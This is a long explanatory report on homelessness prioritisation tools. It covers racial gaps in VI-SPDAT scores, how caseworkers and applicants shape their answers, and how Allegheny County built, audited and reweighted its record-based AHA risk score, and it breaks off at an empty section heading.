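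White and Black homeless people may also have different problems. If discrimination and a lack of family wealth push Black people into homelessness even when they are healthy, while white people more often become homeless because of illness or addiction, a survey about illness and addiction will give white people higher scores. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the housing is meant for the sickest people or for those with the fewest other ways out of homelessness.

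Wilkey and colleagues thought the question about homelessness caused by relationships might show such a difference. They suggested that Black people might have closer family networks, and so be less likely to lose their homes this way or to blame relatives for it. But the racial difference on this question was small and not statistically significant in their data.

Alameda County, which includes Oakland, offers better evidence of real differences. It uses its own assessment instead of the VI-SPDAT, and Black households scored lower on that too. Focus Strategies' *Equity Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's study of about 4,000 crisis assessments and 4,500 housing assessments, found that white households were older and reported more health conditions and more impairments of sight and hearing. People may hide an illness from an interviewer but have much less reason to hide their age, so at least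 part of the gap is probably real.

The consultants tested several ways to close the gap. Giving priority to people without health insurance made no difference. Using fewer categories for the number of health conditions reduced the gap, and adding points based on a person's zip code removed it for adult-only households. Focus Strategies recommended doing both, which equalised the average scores for families as well.

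A zip code can stand in for some of the disadvantages that come with race, which is useful because OrgCode's advisers had warned that scoring race directly would break fair housing law. But equal average scores are the wrong target if needs differ. If white applicants really are older and sicker, equalizing the averages could miss more of them. Changes can also affect other groups, as the same consultants had found in 2021, when the changes that would help Black households risked creating a new gap, mainly for Latino households.

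The interviewer may also affect scores. One manager told Grainger that Black people in her area scored about a point lower than white people. She thought they might distrust an assessor who didn't look like them. When CESTTRR surveyed 45 service providers in Los Angeles in 2020, more than two-thirds named the sensitivity of the questions as a challenge, 52 percent named clients' trust, and 27 percent named a difference in race between interviewer and client. Only 6 percent of these providers were Black, so they may have underestimated the problem. In interviews, providers and clients also complained that staff often gave clients the scoring survey at their first meeting, before they had built any trust.

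Chantel Jones, a Black woman who spent most of four years in a shelter on Los Angeles's skid row, scored too low for housing the first time she took the survey. A few years later she took it again with a case manager she trusted more. She told The Markup that she had revealed more about her drinking and mental health, and her score went up. She moved into a studio apartment about a year later. Her case shows how much an interviewer can matter to one person, but distrust of interviewers can explain a racial gap only if it is more common among Black people than among white people. Most communities don't record who conducted the interview, so Wilkey and colleagues could not test this.

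Whatever the causes are, they don't operate everywhere. A manager in a mostly Hispanic area told Grainger that the real inequality there was shelters turning away families who didn't speak Spanish. In another system, Indigenous people scored higher than white people, which put them at a disadvantage because most providers there offered RRH and wanted clients who scored between 6 and 10. People who scored 12 or higher often got nothing.

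### Do lower scores mean less housing?

In Los Angeles, Black people seem to have received at least their share of housing despite their lower scores. A 2018 report by the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which runs coordinated entry there, found that Black people were slightly over-represented in its permanent housing programmes compared with their share of the homeless population. Latino people were slightly under-represented.

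This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the survey kept Black people out of housing, and with accounts from people who work with the system. Marc Tousignant of the housing non-profit Enterprise Community Partners, for example, told The Markup that among eligible people "the top score is going to get the offer".

Black people could do well in spite of their scores if more of them met buildings' special criteria or had persistent case managers. Some buildings accept only veterans, older people or people with a particular condition, and case managers can ask LAHSA for an exception when they think a score is too low. The housing data that LAHSA gave The Markup can't show whether this happened, because they count everyone who got a home as permanently housed, without distinguishing people who found one on their own from those whom staff matched to a vacancy.

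CESTTRR also found that Black people received permanent housing at higher rates, but it counted RRH and PSH together. Black people could therefore have received more housing overall but less PSH, which lasts longer.

Comparing a group's share of housing with its share of the homeless population can also mislead, because need may differ between groups. Suppose Black people are 30 percent of a city's homeless population and receive 32 percent of its vacancies. They are over-represented by headcount, but if they are 40 percent of the people who will come to serious harm without a home, they are still getting too little. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow individuals from score to referral to lease and compare Black and white people with similar needs.

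In Alameda County, the consultants found lower scores for Black households in 2021. The county then checked who had enrolled in housing programmes and found no disparities, so it decided to keep the assessment unchanged and collect more data. When the consultants returned in 2024, Black households were still scoring lower, and fewer of them than expected qualified for the housing queue.

### A survey that favours Black applicants

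Some screening tools produce the opposite gap. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) examined about 55,000 applications to homelessness prevention programmes in Oakland and five counties in the San Francisco Bay Area between May 2021 and July 2025. These programmes help people at risk of losing their homes, mostly by paying overdue rent. The programmes gave priority to 67 percent of Black applicants, compared with just over 60 percent of all applicants and 49 percent of Asian applicants.

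The tool has 14 to 20 questions and gives points for things like living without a lease, having a disability or having children at home. Anyone who has been homeless in the past two years gets priority automatically, and 28 percent of Black applicants had been, compared with about 21 percent of all applicants. People apply online, sometimes with help from a community group, so many never have to describe their lives to a stranger in person. Most of these applicants still have homes, and the tool is meant to predict who will lose them, so comparing it with the VI-SPDAT can't show which difference between the tools matters, or whether better questions and no interviewer would fix the VI-SPDAT.

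A high score didn't guarantee a payment. By March 2026, the programmes had paid 54 percent of priority applicants. The rate was 60 percent for Hispanic priority applicants and 47 percent for white ones. In Oakland, where two-thirds of applicants were Black, the programmes had paid 37 percent of priority applicants who had recently been homeless and 55 percent of other priority applicants. Klingmann and Gross suggest that people in the worst situations may be harder to reach. Still, 37 to 38 percent of all Black applicants received a payment, compared with 33 percent of applicants overall.

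Klingmann and Gross warn that these differences do not prove that the tool is biased, and the warning applies equally to a gap that favours Black people. All Home, the non-profit that led the design of the programmes, paid for the study, but the caution is justified. The figures show who got priority and who got paid, but not who later became homeless, so nobody can tell whether the tool gave Black applicants too much priority, too little or the right amount.

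## Do people shape their answers to get a higher score?

Both homeless people and the caseworkers who interview them shape answers to get a higher score. It is unclear how often this happens, because most of the evidence comes from people describing what they or their colleagues do. Some of this shaping makes the score more accurate.

Ruth, the invented applicant with lung disease, scored 6 on the VI-SPDAT and needs 8 to reach the range for PSH. She could get there in several ways, and people sometimes call all of them gaming.

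Ruth's caseworker could coach her. If he mentions before the interview that enjoyable activities lower the score by a point, she may leave out the choir. She could also exaggerate without any help. She has had three contacts with hospitals and police in six months and the threshold is four, so inventing one police visit would add a point. Doing both would bring her score to 8.

An applicant could take the survey again. A higher score might mean that her life has got worse, but answers also vary by chance. Suppose her correct score is 7 and each survey gives her 6, 7 or 8 with equal probability. Her chance of scoring 8 at least once is 33 percent with one survey, 56 percent with two and 70 percent with three. If her CoC counts the highest score, she can get an 8 by retaking the survey enough times.

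Ruth's score could also rise because she tells the truth. Suppose she had hidden a drinking problem and depression, which had both made her lose housing. Admitting them adds one point each, and because she already has the point for physical health, she gets a third point for having all three problems. Her score goes from 6 to 9 although nothing in her life has changed. An official who sees only the scores can't tell this increase from one caused by coaching.

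### What caseworkers do

Evelin Montoya matches homeless people to vacancies for The People Concern, a non-profit that works in and around Los Angeles's skid row. She and a colleague start with the people who score 17, 16 and 15. She told The Markup that some case managers were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17", because they knew a higher score meant housing.

A person can honestly score 17 on the adult survey only if they are at least 60 and have every other problem on the form. If Montoya meant it literally, the scores in these caseloads can't all be honest. But her account doesn't show who changed the answers. The case managers may have coached their clients, interpreted vague answers generously or filled in the form themselves. Brown and colleagues, who found that most people surveyed twice got different scores, suggested that staff might be misreporting scores to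 help clients get housing, according to CESTTRR. Their other hypotheses were poor training and people's wish to make a good impression.

One Los Angeles provider described a milder practice to CESTTRR's researchers in July 2021. When the agency wants to help a client "increase their housing score", the provider outlines the questions to them a week or two before the new survey so that they can prepare answers. The provider explained that many clients distrust programmes and need to know why they are going through the process again. After such a conversation, Ruth might be more willing to admit her drinking, but she might also learn not to mention the choir.

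Workers can coach clients without lying, by choosing which true facts to include so that the client's story fits the criteria. *Fitting Stories*, a study of outreach workers, describes how they present homeless clients as qualified for housing, negotiating the story with both the client and the staff who control access. The study treats the outreach workers as "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for frontline staff who in effect make policy through their discretion.

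Some workers may also believe they are correcting the survey. Koumoundouros, Petry and colleagues (2025) report in *Playing God* that 20 staff in Los Angeles struggled to decide whom to assess and when, and how to make scores reflect clients' real vulnerability. The survey gives one point for all physical illness, so a worker whose client is dying of liver failure might add two false points elsewhere. This might put the client nearer the right place in the queue, and would save the worker from asking for an exception later, but it would also push back people just as ill whose caseworkers follow the rules. These interviews came from the CESTTRR project, so they don't independently confirm its findings.

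### Trust, mood and prompting

Answers change even when nobody is trying to raise the score. In *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research*, Moon and Guha (2024) cite a 2019 study of algorithms in homelessness services by Karusala and colleagues for the finding that these tools fail to account for the details of a case and for how caseworkers and clients interact. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), a study of frontline work in Toronto, also draws on Karusala and colleagues to argue that conflicts of values among workers who collect data significantly affect its accuracy and consistency. This research explains why the interview matters but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

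In CESTTRR's interviews with 20 providers and 10 clients, a provider who works with young people said that some don't fully open up even at the third meeting. Another interviewee said that people who have just moved into a new place may still be in shock, and may hold back details without realising it. The researchers later advised staff to check that clients weren't exhausted, hungry or thirsty before starting. One client hadn't realised that the intake questions were an assessment.

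Prompting matters because the questions are hard to follow. When CESTTRR tested its revised survey in 2022, a case manager said she had to put "my own version" into explaining the original survey's questions. Two interviewers who explain a question differently may get different answers from the same person. The setting matters too. A case manager with a private office thought clients told her more than they told colleagues in open cubicles.

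Most of these effects lower the score, because tired or distrustful people leave things out, but coaching raises it. An applicant surveyed by a stranger on her first day can therefore fall behind both because she withholds information and because other applicants have had help.

### Looking for inflation in the scores

If many caseworkers were raising clients' scores to qualify them for PSH, there should be unusually few scores of 7 and unusually many of 8. Where matchers start with the highest scores, scores should drift towards 17 instead. In 2019 and 2020, Los Angeles gave priority for PSH to people who scored 8 or more and for RRH to people who scored 11 or less, which gave caseworkers conflicting incentives. Someone who scored from 8 to 11 had priority for both, so a caseworker who wanted any housing quickly had reason not to raise a client's score above 11.

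Comparing assessors would be more informative, especially with records of what later happened to their clients. Suppose two caseworkers have similar clients, but one gives an average score of 12 and the other 8. If the first worker's clients don't later need hospital care more often, that worker's scores are probably inflated. If they do, the first worker has probably learned things that the second missed. The test works only if the clients really are similar, since some caseworkers specialise in the sickest people.

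The published figures on repeat surveys are only indirect evidence of whether people shape their answers. CESTTRR's data contained 71,747 surveys of 54,543 people, so about 24 percent of the surveys were repeats. That shows reassessment was common, but not whether scores went up or why. According to NLIHC, the Utah researchers suggested that scores were more consistent when the same worker did both surveys because familiarity leads to more open conversation. But scores would also be consistent if the worker inflated them both times.

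The testimony establishes that coaching happens and that trust can change a score, but not how much of the ranking is false. The evidence is weakest for applicants who exaggerate on their own. HUD's *Assessment Tools for Allocating Homelessness Assistance* (2015) records a warning from an expert panel in November 2014 that people might try to "game the system", particularly where closed-ended questions let them predict which answer leads to which programme. The panel gave no examples. It had the VI-SPDAT to review, and its members included Iain De Jong of OrgCode. The 2015 version of the VI-SPDAT kept the closed-ended questions.

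### How honest applicants fall behind

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Debts and police contacts may be reasonable signs of trouble when nobody gains by reporting them, but once they earn points towards a flat, people's answers also depend on whether they know how the scoring works.

In a hypothetical example, six applicants compete for three vacancies. Their honest scores rank them correctly by need. Ben, Dee and Finn's caseworker starts coaching them, which adds four points to each of their scores. Carl and Eve's caseworker sees this and does the same. Ana's caseworker refuses. Bold scores mark the people who get housing.

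| Applicant | Everyone honest | One caseworker coaches | A second joins in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **13** | **13** | 13 |
| Ben | **12** | **16** | **16** |
| Carl | **11** | 11 | **15** |
| Dee | 10 | **14** | **14** |
| Eve | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Finn | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Carl loses his place to Dee, who needs it less. His caseworker can get it back only by coaching too, and then Ana, who has the greatest need, loses hers. Nobody has to be greedy for this to happen. Carl's caseworker may dislike coaching and still conclude that being honest is making clients lose their homes.

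If Ana's caseworker gave in as well, everyone would have four extra points and the original order would return. Unequal coaching is what distorts the ranking. But even equal coaching would distort it if the added points were large enough, because the scale ends at 17. If every caseworker added eight points, five of the six people would score 17 and their order would depend on a tie-breaker.

Applicants who disclose more can also move ahead of others, but for a better reason. Chantel Jones scored higher once she had a case manager she trusted. If what she told that case manager was true, her first score was too low. The process was unfair to people who had the same problems but never got a second interview with someone they trusted.

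### What might prevent it

The simplest defence is to keep applicants from knowing how the scoring works. Case managers in Los Angeles received a 35-page packet with the instruction "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS." The stated reason was to avoid alienating people by treating them as numbers, but secrecy should also make it harder for applicants to exaggerate. It doesn't prevent coaching, since caseworkers know the scoring, and it may even make things worse by leaving applicants dependent on a caseworker who is willing to help. Anyone could also find the form online, where OrgCode had made it free to download.

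Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. When Jones found out she had scored too low, she kept asking her first case manager why, and he didn't know. People in Los Angeles could ask for a new survey, but only those who knew about the score had a reason to. HUD's panel noted that openness also keeps people from waiting for help that isn't coming, because they know what they will and won't get. A CoC could at least tell everyone what the survey is for and how to challenge the result, even if it kept the points for each answer secret.

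Training is more promising as a way to improve disclosure than as a way to reduce coaching. Montoya said that some case managers gave the survey a week into their first social services job with no training or guidance. CESTTRR gave 18 case managers two hours of training, including role-play, and had them try a shorter survey on 49 clients. The script included offers of breaks after hard questions and a promise that clients would not be punished for answering "yes" to some of the most sensitive ones. Afterwards, case managers said they thought clients had been more honest. One had worked with two clients for over a year and still learned new things about them.

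The test could not show whether answers to the new survey were more accurate, because the researchers did not keep them. Most of the clients they chose had taken the old survey within the previous year, so they could have compared the two sets of answers. The new survey also didn't decide who got housing, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. If it did decide, better rapport might lead to both more truthful answers and more coaching.

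CESTTRR predicted that better interviews would raise average scores even if people's circumstances stayed the same. More people would then pass a cut-off based on the old answers, and anyone with a score from an old interview would be at a disadvantage until their next interview.

Staff could also check the answers. OrgCode's *Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (SPDAT)* (2020), the long assessment, relies on the assessor to back up what people say with evidence. OrgCode's 2021 statement lists observation, service records and, with the person's consent, the views of other professionals as sources of this evidence. The VI-SPDAT relies mainly on people's own accounts. Homeless Hub (2018) reports that its first version also had interviewers rate four things themselves, including physical health and substance use. These ratings depended on the interviewer's impression.

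Staff can check some answers more easily than others. In CESTTRR's revised survey, more than 24 hours in police detention is worth five points, while most other answers are worth one. A false "yes" would raise a score a lot, but staff could often catch it by checking jail records. No record is likely to show whether someone has tricked Ruth into doing things she didn't want to do. If staff required proof of every answer, they would catch some exaggeration, but they would also take points from people who had never told a doctor or the police what happened to them.

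Another approach is to make extra points worth less. In Los Angeles, LAHSA now uses the score to decide who is eligible instead of ranking people by it, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025). Once a client is eligible, a caseworker gains nothing by turning a 12 into a 17. There is still a reason to inflate scores just below the cut-off, and eligible people have to be chosen some other way. More than 60 percent of the people surveyed qualified under the old cut-off of 8, far more than the city could house. Several members of HUD's panel thought a lottery was the fairest way to choose. People in the lottery would have no reason to seek a higher score, but its supporters conceded that it would not use the housing most efficiently.

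Allegheny County went further and replaced most interviews with a score calculated from government records. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes the old survey's questions about drug use, risky behaviour and mental health as potentially invasive. Without an interview, a caseworker can't coach Ruth's answers, and she has no reason to hide her choir. But she also loses the chance to explain herself to someone she trusts, and if she has never told a doctor about her depression, the records won't include it.

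## What changes when a county predicts harm from its own records?

On 28 August 2020, Allegheny County stopped scoring most applicants by interview and began using the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a score from 1 to 10 that software calculates from the county's administrative data. Unlike the VI-SPDAT, the AHA predicts specific outcomes, so its designers had to decide which events housing should prevent.

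In *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020), the county's Department of Human Services gives its aim as helping people with "the greatest risk of future harms if they remained unhoused". Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues' *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (2020), an audit of the tool by the consultancy Eticas, reports a stricter aim from a year earlier, which was to find people who faced the most harm and were also likely to stay homeless without help. The 2020 AHA predicted harm, but the county did not add a prediction of continued homelessness until 2025.

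### From records to a score

When Ruth contacts the county's coordinated entry office, a worker confirms that she is homeless, checks which programmes she could enter and runs the AHA. The software collects her records from the county's data warehouse. If the county's file on her is less than 90 days old, the worker instead gives her a short survey called the Alt-AHA.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the New Zealand university group that led the design, used about 370 facts about each person, including 126 on health, 69 on child welfare, 65 on court involvement and 54 on earlier use of homelessness services. For families, it used another 736 about the other adults and children. The health records cover only treatment that Medicaid or the county paid for, but this leaves out few applicants because more than 90 percent had Medicaid or no insurance.

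Three models use these facts to estimate a person's chances of having an inpatient mental health stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits in the next 12 months. The designers fitted the models to 3,805 past assessments and tested them on another 1,726. They used LASSO, a form of regression that gives each fact a weight and sets most of the weights to zero. The jail model kept 34 facts, the emergency room model 25 and the mental health model 77. Past diagnoses, months in jail and traffic cases in the local courts each remained in at least one model, so Ruth's unpaid parking fines could affect her score if they went to court.

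The makers of the VI-SPDAT chose every weight themselves. In the AHA, the data determine the weights inside each model, but the designers still had to decide how to combine the three. They ranked applicants on each model and divided them into 20 equal groups, so that group 20 holds the 5 percent at highest risk. Each group earns points:

| Group on one model | Points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5 |
| 18 to 19 | 4 |
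| 15 to 17 | 3 |
| 10 to 14 | 2 |
| 5 to 9 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 |

The software adds the points from the three models to get a total between 0 and 15. It then sorts the totals and divides them into ten equal groups, and the top group scores 10.

Ruth has made one emergency visit and has never been in jail or a psychiatric ward. If she falls between groups 5 and 9 on all three models, she gets 3 points, compared with an average of 5.55 for all applicants. Dale, the invented applicant with eight emergency visits, has also had a jail booking and a psychiatric stay in the past year. If he falls in group 20 on every model, he gets the maximum of 15 points.

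The designers considered using one model to predict whether any of the events would happen. They rejected it because emergency visits are the most common event, so the model would have favoured people likely to make them. Giving each event equal points avoids that problem, and also makes a high risk of jail count as much as a high risk of psychiatric crisis.

### Whose idea of harm?

The designers decided not to predict death, the obvious target, because only about 1.5 percent of the adults in their data died within a year, too few to train a model. They also saw ethical problems, such as how to tell someone about the prediction.

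They built a model to predict contact with substance use services, and it was the most accurate one. They dropped it because a drug user in treatment may be safer than one who isn't, and because the people it ranked highest were not clearly more likely to die.

The three remaining targets are all expensive encounters with public institutions, so an official who only wanted to spend less on hospitals and jails might have picked the same list. The county presents these events as signs of harm, not as costs, and its decision to drop substance use treatment supports that account, since treatment costs public money too. In practice, though, the objective is narrower than preventing harm, because the AHA can rank people only by harm that appears in government records.

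Like the VI-SPDAT, the AHA can therefore miss people such as Ruth, who stay away from hospitals. Its designers admitted this. Castillo and colleagues added that it can also miss immigrants who avoid the police. They compared the problem to one that Obermeyer and colleagues had found in an algorithm that chose hospital patients for extra care. That algorithm predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm ranked healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

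Jail bookings are the hardest prediction target to interpret. A booking may harm the person jailed, cost the county money and follow an offence against somebody else. All three are reasons to want fewer bookings, but they belong to different objectives, and the tool assigns the same points whichever objective the county is pursuing.

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines a pseudonymous tool whose description matches the AHA. County workers, service providers and homeless people raised concerns about the tool's overall objective as well as its data and design.

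The designers used deaths to check whether their targets were reasonable. In their data, people who scored 10 were 3.6 times as likely to die within a year as everyone else. In a January 2026 FAQ, Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives a lower figure, 2.09 times, and concludes that the targets are a good proxy for harm. They are better than nothing, but if the top-scoring tenth are 2.09 times as likely to die as the rest, about 81 percent of deaths still happen among people with lower scores. The designers also had to leave people who died within the year out of the training data, because nobody could know whether they would have gone to jail or hospital in the rest of the year. A county that mainly wanted to prevent deaths would probably want a different tool.

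### The audit before launch

Eticas finished its audit in March 2020, five months before the launch. The auditors compared groups by false negative rate, which is the share of people the tool had not rated as high risk among those who had one of the harmful events.

Among single adults who went on to have a psychiatric stay, the tool missed 54 percent of the women and 41 percent of the men. For frequent emergency visits, it missed 57 percent of the women and 41 percent of the men. Castillo and colleagues treated a difference as problematic only when one rate was more than 50 percent higher than the other. The women's rates were 32 and 39 percent higher, so the researchers rated the risk to women as medium and wrote that the tool "slightly" under-protected them. That seems generous, because the 16-point gap for emergency visits is nearly three times the gap between Black and white people that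 CESTTRR found in the Los Angeles survey, although the two studies measured misses differently.

Racial differences were smaller and varied by outcome. The tool missed white single adults a little more often on psychiatric stays and emergency visits, but missed Black single adults more often on jail bookings (62 percent versus 52 percent). It also missed single veterans more often than other single adults.

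The auditors' most doubtful conclusion was that there was little danger of the model failing to measure a person's risk of homelessness over the next 12 months. Homelessness was not one of the model's targets, and the auditors' evidence was indirect, consisting of error rates for different groups on psychiatric stays, emergency visits and jail. They repeatedly described the AHA as predicting homelessness, even in the audit's title, which may be why they did not test whether it could.

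The Allegheny County Department of Human Services generally agreed with the audit in *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020). It acknowledged that even a slight disadvantage for women was a concern, and said that the researchers would monitor errors by gender after the launch. Chronically homeless people would go first when scores were tied, and veteran status would also break ties. In its reply on race, the county welcomed the lack of disparities between "different age groups", apparently because someone copied the sentence from the paragraph on age.

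Eticas had recommended rebuilding the model at least once a year, and the county said it had asked the researchers to do so after one year. The county updated the AHA in November 2020, after the pandemic had changed how people used hospitals and jails, but not again until August 2025. By then the score seems to have become less accurate. In the designers' 2020 test, the AHA was 83 percent accurate for psychiatric stays and 79 percent for emergency visits. When the county tested the November 2020 version on newer data, the figures were 66 and 68 percent. The two tests used different people, which may explain some of the drop.

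### Adding homelessness

These percentages are AUCs, the measure that the county also used to compare the AHA with the VI-SPDAT. Suppose four people apply. Two, with scores of 9 and 4, are homeless again within the year. The other two, with scores of 7 and 2, are not. There are four ways to pair someone who became homeless again with someone who didn't, and the person who became homeless again has the higher score in three of them. The AUC is therefore 75 percent, compared with an average of 50 percent for random scores.

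The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), compares the new version of the tool with the old one. The January 2026 FAQ adds figures for the VI-SPDAT, but the comparison is rough because at least some of those figures come from older data.

| AUC for each outcome | VI-SPDAT | AHA, November 2020 | AHA, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
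| Mental health inpatient stay | 59% | 66% | 71% |
| Four or more emergency visits | 57% | 68% | 66% |
| Jail booking | 57% | 73% | 72% |
| Any homelessness | 52% | 54% | 68% |

For five years, the county ranked homeless people with a score that was barely better than chance at predicting who would be homeless again. The update corrected much of this weakness with almost no loss of accuracy in the other predictions. Among people who scored 8 to 10, 56 percent were homeless again within a year under the updated score, compared with 41 percent under the old one.

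Part of the improvement may come from newer data and methods rather than the new target. The county trained the new version on 18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024, about twice as many as before, and used random forests, which combine many decision trees. Even the new models for jail, psychiatric stays and emergency visits, each used alone, predict homelessness better than the full old score did, with AUCs of 57 to 63 percent.

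In 2020 the designers had considered predicting future homelessness and rejected the idea. Their three trial models had AUCs of 66 to 72 percent, which they called "not good". They were more troubled that the people these models ranked highest seemed less likely to die than everyone else, although the numbers were too small to be sure. One reason is that people must survive to keep using shelters. The designers concluded that the people recorded as homeless for a long time are probably not those actually most at risk of long-term homelessness.

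In 2025 the county added a homelessness model with an AUC of 71 percent, no better than the best of the rejected models. The county had changed its mind about what the score was for. It now cites evidence that rapid re-housing and permanent supportive housing "effectively eliminate" the risk of future homelessness, and reasons that the people most likely to stay homeless are those housing would help most. This restores the part of the 2019 aim that the first version left out.

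The new target still depends on government files. The county counts someone as homeless again if they use a shelter or have contact with street outreach workers within 12 months, as 32 percent of the people in the training data did. Some of the others will have found a home, but anyone who spent the year in a car without meeting an outreach worker also counts as not homeless.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services goes further in a separate study, *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, which judges housing by the number of shelter days it prevents. Housing someone who would never enter a shelter therefore counts as no benefit. The department estimates that giving housing to the people with the longest predicted shelter stays would prevent 120 percent more shelter days than following the federal criteria.

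### How much should homelessness count?

In the new score, homelessness has half the weight and each of the three older outcomes has a sixth. The points for the older outcomes stay the same, but the points for homelessness triple, so group 20 earns 15 and groups 5 to 9 earn 3. The maximum total is 30.

Suppose Ruth has spent months in a shelter and falls in group 20 for homelessness, while Dale has rarely used shelters and falls between groups 5 and 9.

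| Applicant | Psychiatric stay | Jail | Emergency visits | Old total | Homelessness | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dale | 5 | 5 | 5 | **15** | 3 | **18** |
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** | 15 | **18** |

Dale was far ahead of Ruth under the old rules. Now they are tied, although neither of them has changed. Ruth has gone from below the old average of 5.55 to well above the new average of 11.1. Whether 18 points are enough for a 10 depends on everyone else's totals.

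The tie exists only because the county chose a weight of exactly one half. Let *w* be the weight on homelessness, and put both parts of the score on a scale from 0 to 5:

score = (1 − *w*) × (average points for the three older outcomes) + *w* × (points for homelessness)

With a weight of *w*, Dale scores 5 − 4*w* and Ruth scores 1 + 4*w*. Dale leads by 3.4 to 2.6 when the weight is 0.4, and Ruth leads by the same margin when it is 0.6. The county's methodology report explains why homelessness belongs in the score but gives no reason for a weight of one half.

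Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, developed a way to measure how much such choices matter. They held the number of places fixed, tried every combination of weights, and counted the people who got a place under some weights but not under others. They compared this with a more familiar source of arbitrariness, the choice between models that predict the same target almost equally well. On the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, the choice of target could have a considerably larger effect on who was selected than the choice of model did.

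They mention the AHA as an example of a tool that adds up several predictions, but they did not test it. The choice seems to matter a lot in Allegheny County too. The new homelessness model has an AUC of only 55 percent when used to predict psychiatric stays or frequent emergency visits, and 59 percent for jail, so most of the people it ranks highest are probably not those the other models rank highest.

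Watson-Daniels and colleagues also suggest counting the people who would get a place whatever the weights. If there are few, the people choosing the weights should deliberate more before settling on any. The county could easily get this number by recalculating past scores with homelessness given a quarter, half and three quarters of the weight, and publish how many people score 10 every time.

### Training on people who got no housing

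The county had a technical problem when it rebuilt the model. The AHA had helped decide who got housing since 2020, and housing can reduce the harm that later appears in people's records, as the Los Angeles researchers had recognised. A model trained on those records could therefore link an alarming history to a lower risk of harm.

To prevent this, the county trained the new version only on people who did not get rapid re-housing or permanent supportive housing, so its predictions estimate what will happen to Ruth if she gets no housing. But people left without housing tend to be at lower risk, so the training data would include too few people like Dale.

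The county corrected for this with weights. It first estimated each applicant's chance of getting housing from facts such as their score, whether they were chronically homeless and which caseworker they had. It then gave more weight to people who had been likely to get housing but hadn't. Under the standard formula, each person counts as 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is their chance of getting housing. Suppose 100 applicants resemble Dale and 60 of them get housing. Each of the remaining 40 then counts as 2.5 people, so together they stand in for all 100. If 100 applicants resemble Ruth and only five get housing, each of the other 95 counts as about 1.05. (The summary of the methodology report describes the weights the other way round, but the main text makes clear that the likeliest candidates for housing count more.)

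This works only if the people who missed out resemble those who got housing. If caseworkers argue for clients who are visibly dying, and the files don't show how ill they are, the clients left behind will be healthier than housed clients with similar files. The model would then underestimate the danger to anyone with such a file. The method also can't help with a type of applicant who almost always gets housing, because too few go without it for the model to learn from.

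The original designers had trained the AHA on everyone, including people who got housing. To check this choice, they built a version without those people and found no significant difference in the scores. That was reasonable in 2020, when the AHA had not yet influenced who got housing.

### Does the new score use race?

The county's documents are inconsistent about whether the model uses race. The designers wrote in 2020 that they had never used race as a predictor, and in its January 2026 FAQ the county says the model uses age and gender "but not race". But in the methodology report from the same month, the county lists race and ethnicity among the 30 demographic facts it considered, along with age, sex, education and year of birth.

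A fact on the list may not have ended up in the model, because a selection step removed those that didn't help. But it removed few of the 30 demographic facts. The model for psychiatric stays kept 26 of them, the one for emergency visits 25, the one for jail 27 and the one for homelessness 29. If at least two of the 30 are about race and ethnicity, the homelessness model must use at least one of those, since it left out only one fact.

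Either the FAQ or the table is wrong. Which one is wrong matters because of the legal risk that OrgCode's advisers pointed out. The county could settle the question by publishing the full list of facts each model uses, as the original designers did in 2020.

### Who moves up and who moves down?

Before the AHA launched in 2020, its designers simulated how it and the VI-SPDAT would each distribute a year's vacancies under the same eligibility and priority rules. Of 415 places for single adults, 239, or 58 percent, would go to different people. Under the AHA, Black single adults would gain 76 places, while chronically homeless single adults would lose 56 and women would lose 14. Of 192 places for families, 106 would go to different families, and Black families would lose 14.

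The simulation combines two changes, because the AHA replaced interviews with records and also chose new targets. Its group totals can also mislead. Disabled single adults would lose only five places overall, but 238 of them would lose a place and 233 others would gain one.

For the 2025 update, the county published only group shares among the people most likely to get housing. These are single adults scoring 10 and families scoring 7 or more.

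| Share of likely recipients | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults: women | 30% | 23% |
| Single adults: Black | 52% | 53% |
| Families: women | 83% | 71% |
| Families: Black | 58% | 56% |

The county concluded that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". That is fair for race but hard to accept for gender. If 100 vacancies went to single adults in proportion to these shares, women would get 23 instead of 30, a fall of nearly a quarter. Among families, the share of men would rise from 17 to 29 percent. The county wrote in the same report that more men and fewer women would get housing. Its web page on the tool, *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*, shows a similar fall in the share of women among everyone who scores 10, from 34 to 24 percent.

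If the objective is to prevent homelessness, there is a good argument for ranking men higher. In the county's data, 38 percent of men are homeless again within a year, compared with 26 percent of women. But the lower figure for women may partly reflect how the county counts homelessness. A woman who stays on a friend's sofa or goes back to a violent partner to avoid a shelter won't appear in the records as homeless.

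The county deals with domestic violence outside the score. Workers ask every applicant about it and refer survivors to specialist programmes. The 2020 plans also reserved about half of the short-term places for families for people at risk of it. These measures protect some of the women whom the new score moves down, but not those who are homeless for other reasons.

Castillo and colleagues had asked the county to check in future whether the tool misses women more often than men. The published shares aren't enough to tell, because they cover how many women score highly but not how many women with low scores later come to harm. The county has the records to work this out, but it would need to do so separately for homelessness and for each of the older outcomes, because a score that gives half its weight to homelessness could become fairer to women on one outcome and less fair on another.

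## Did the new tool change who got housed?

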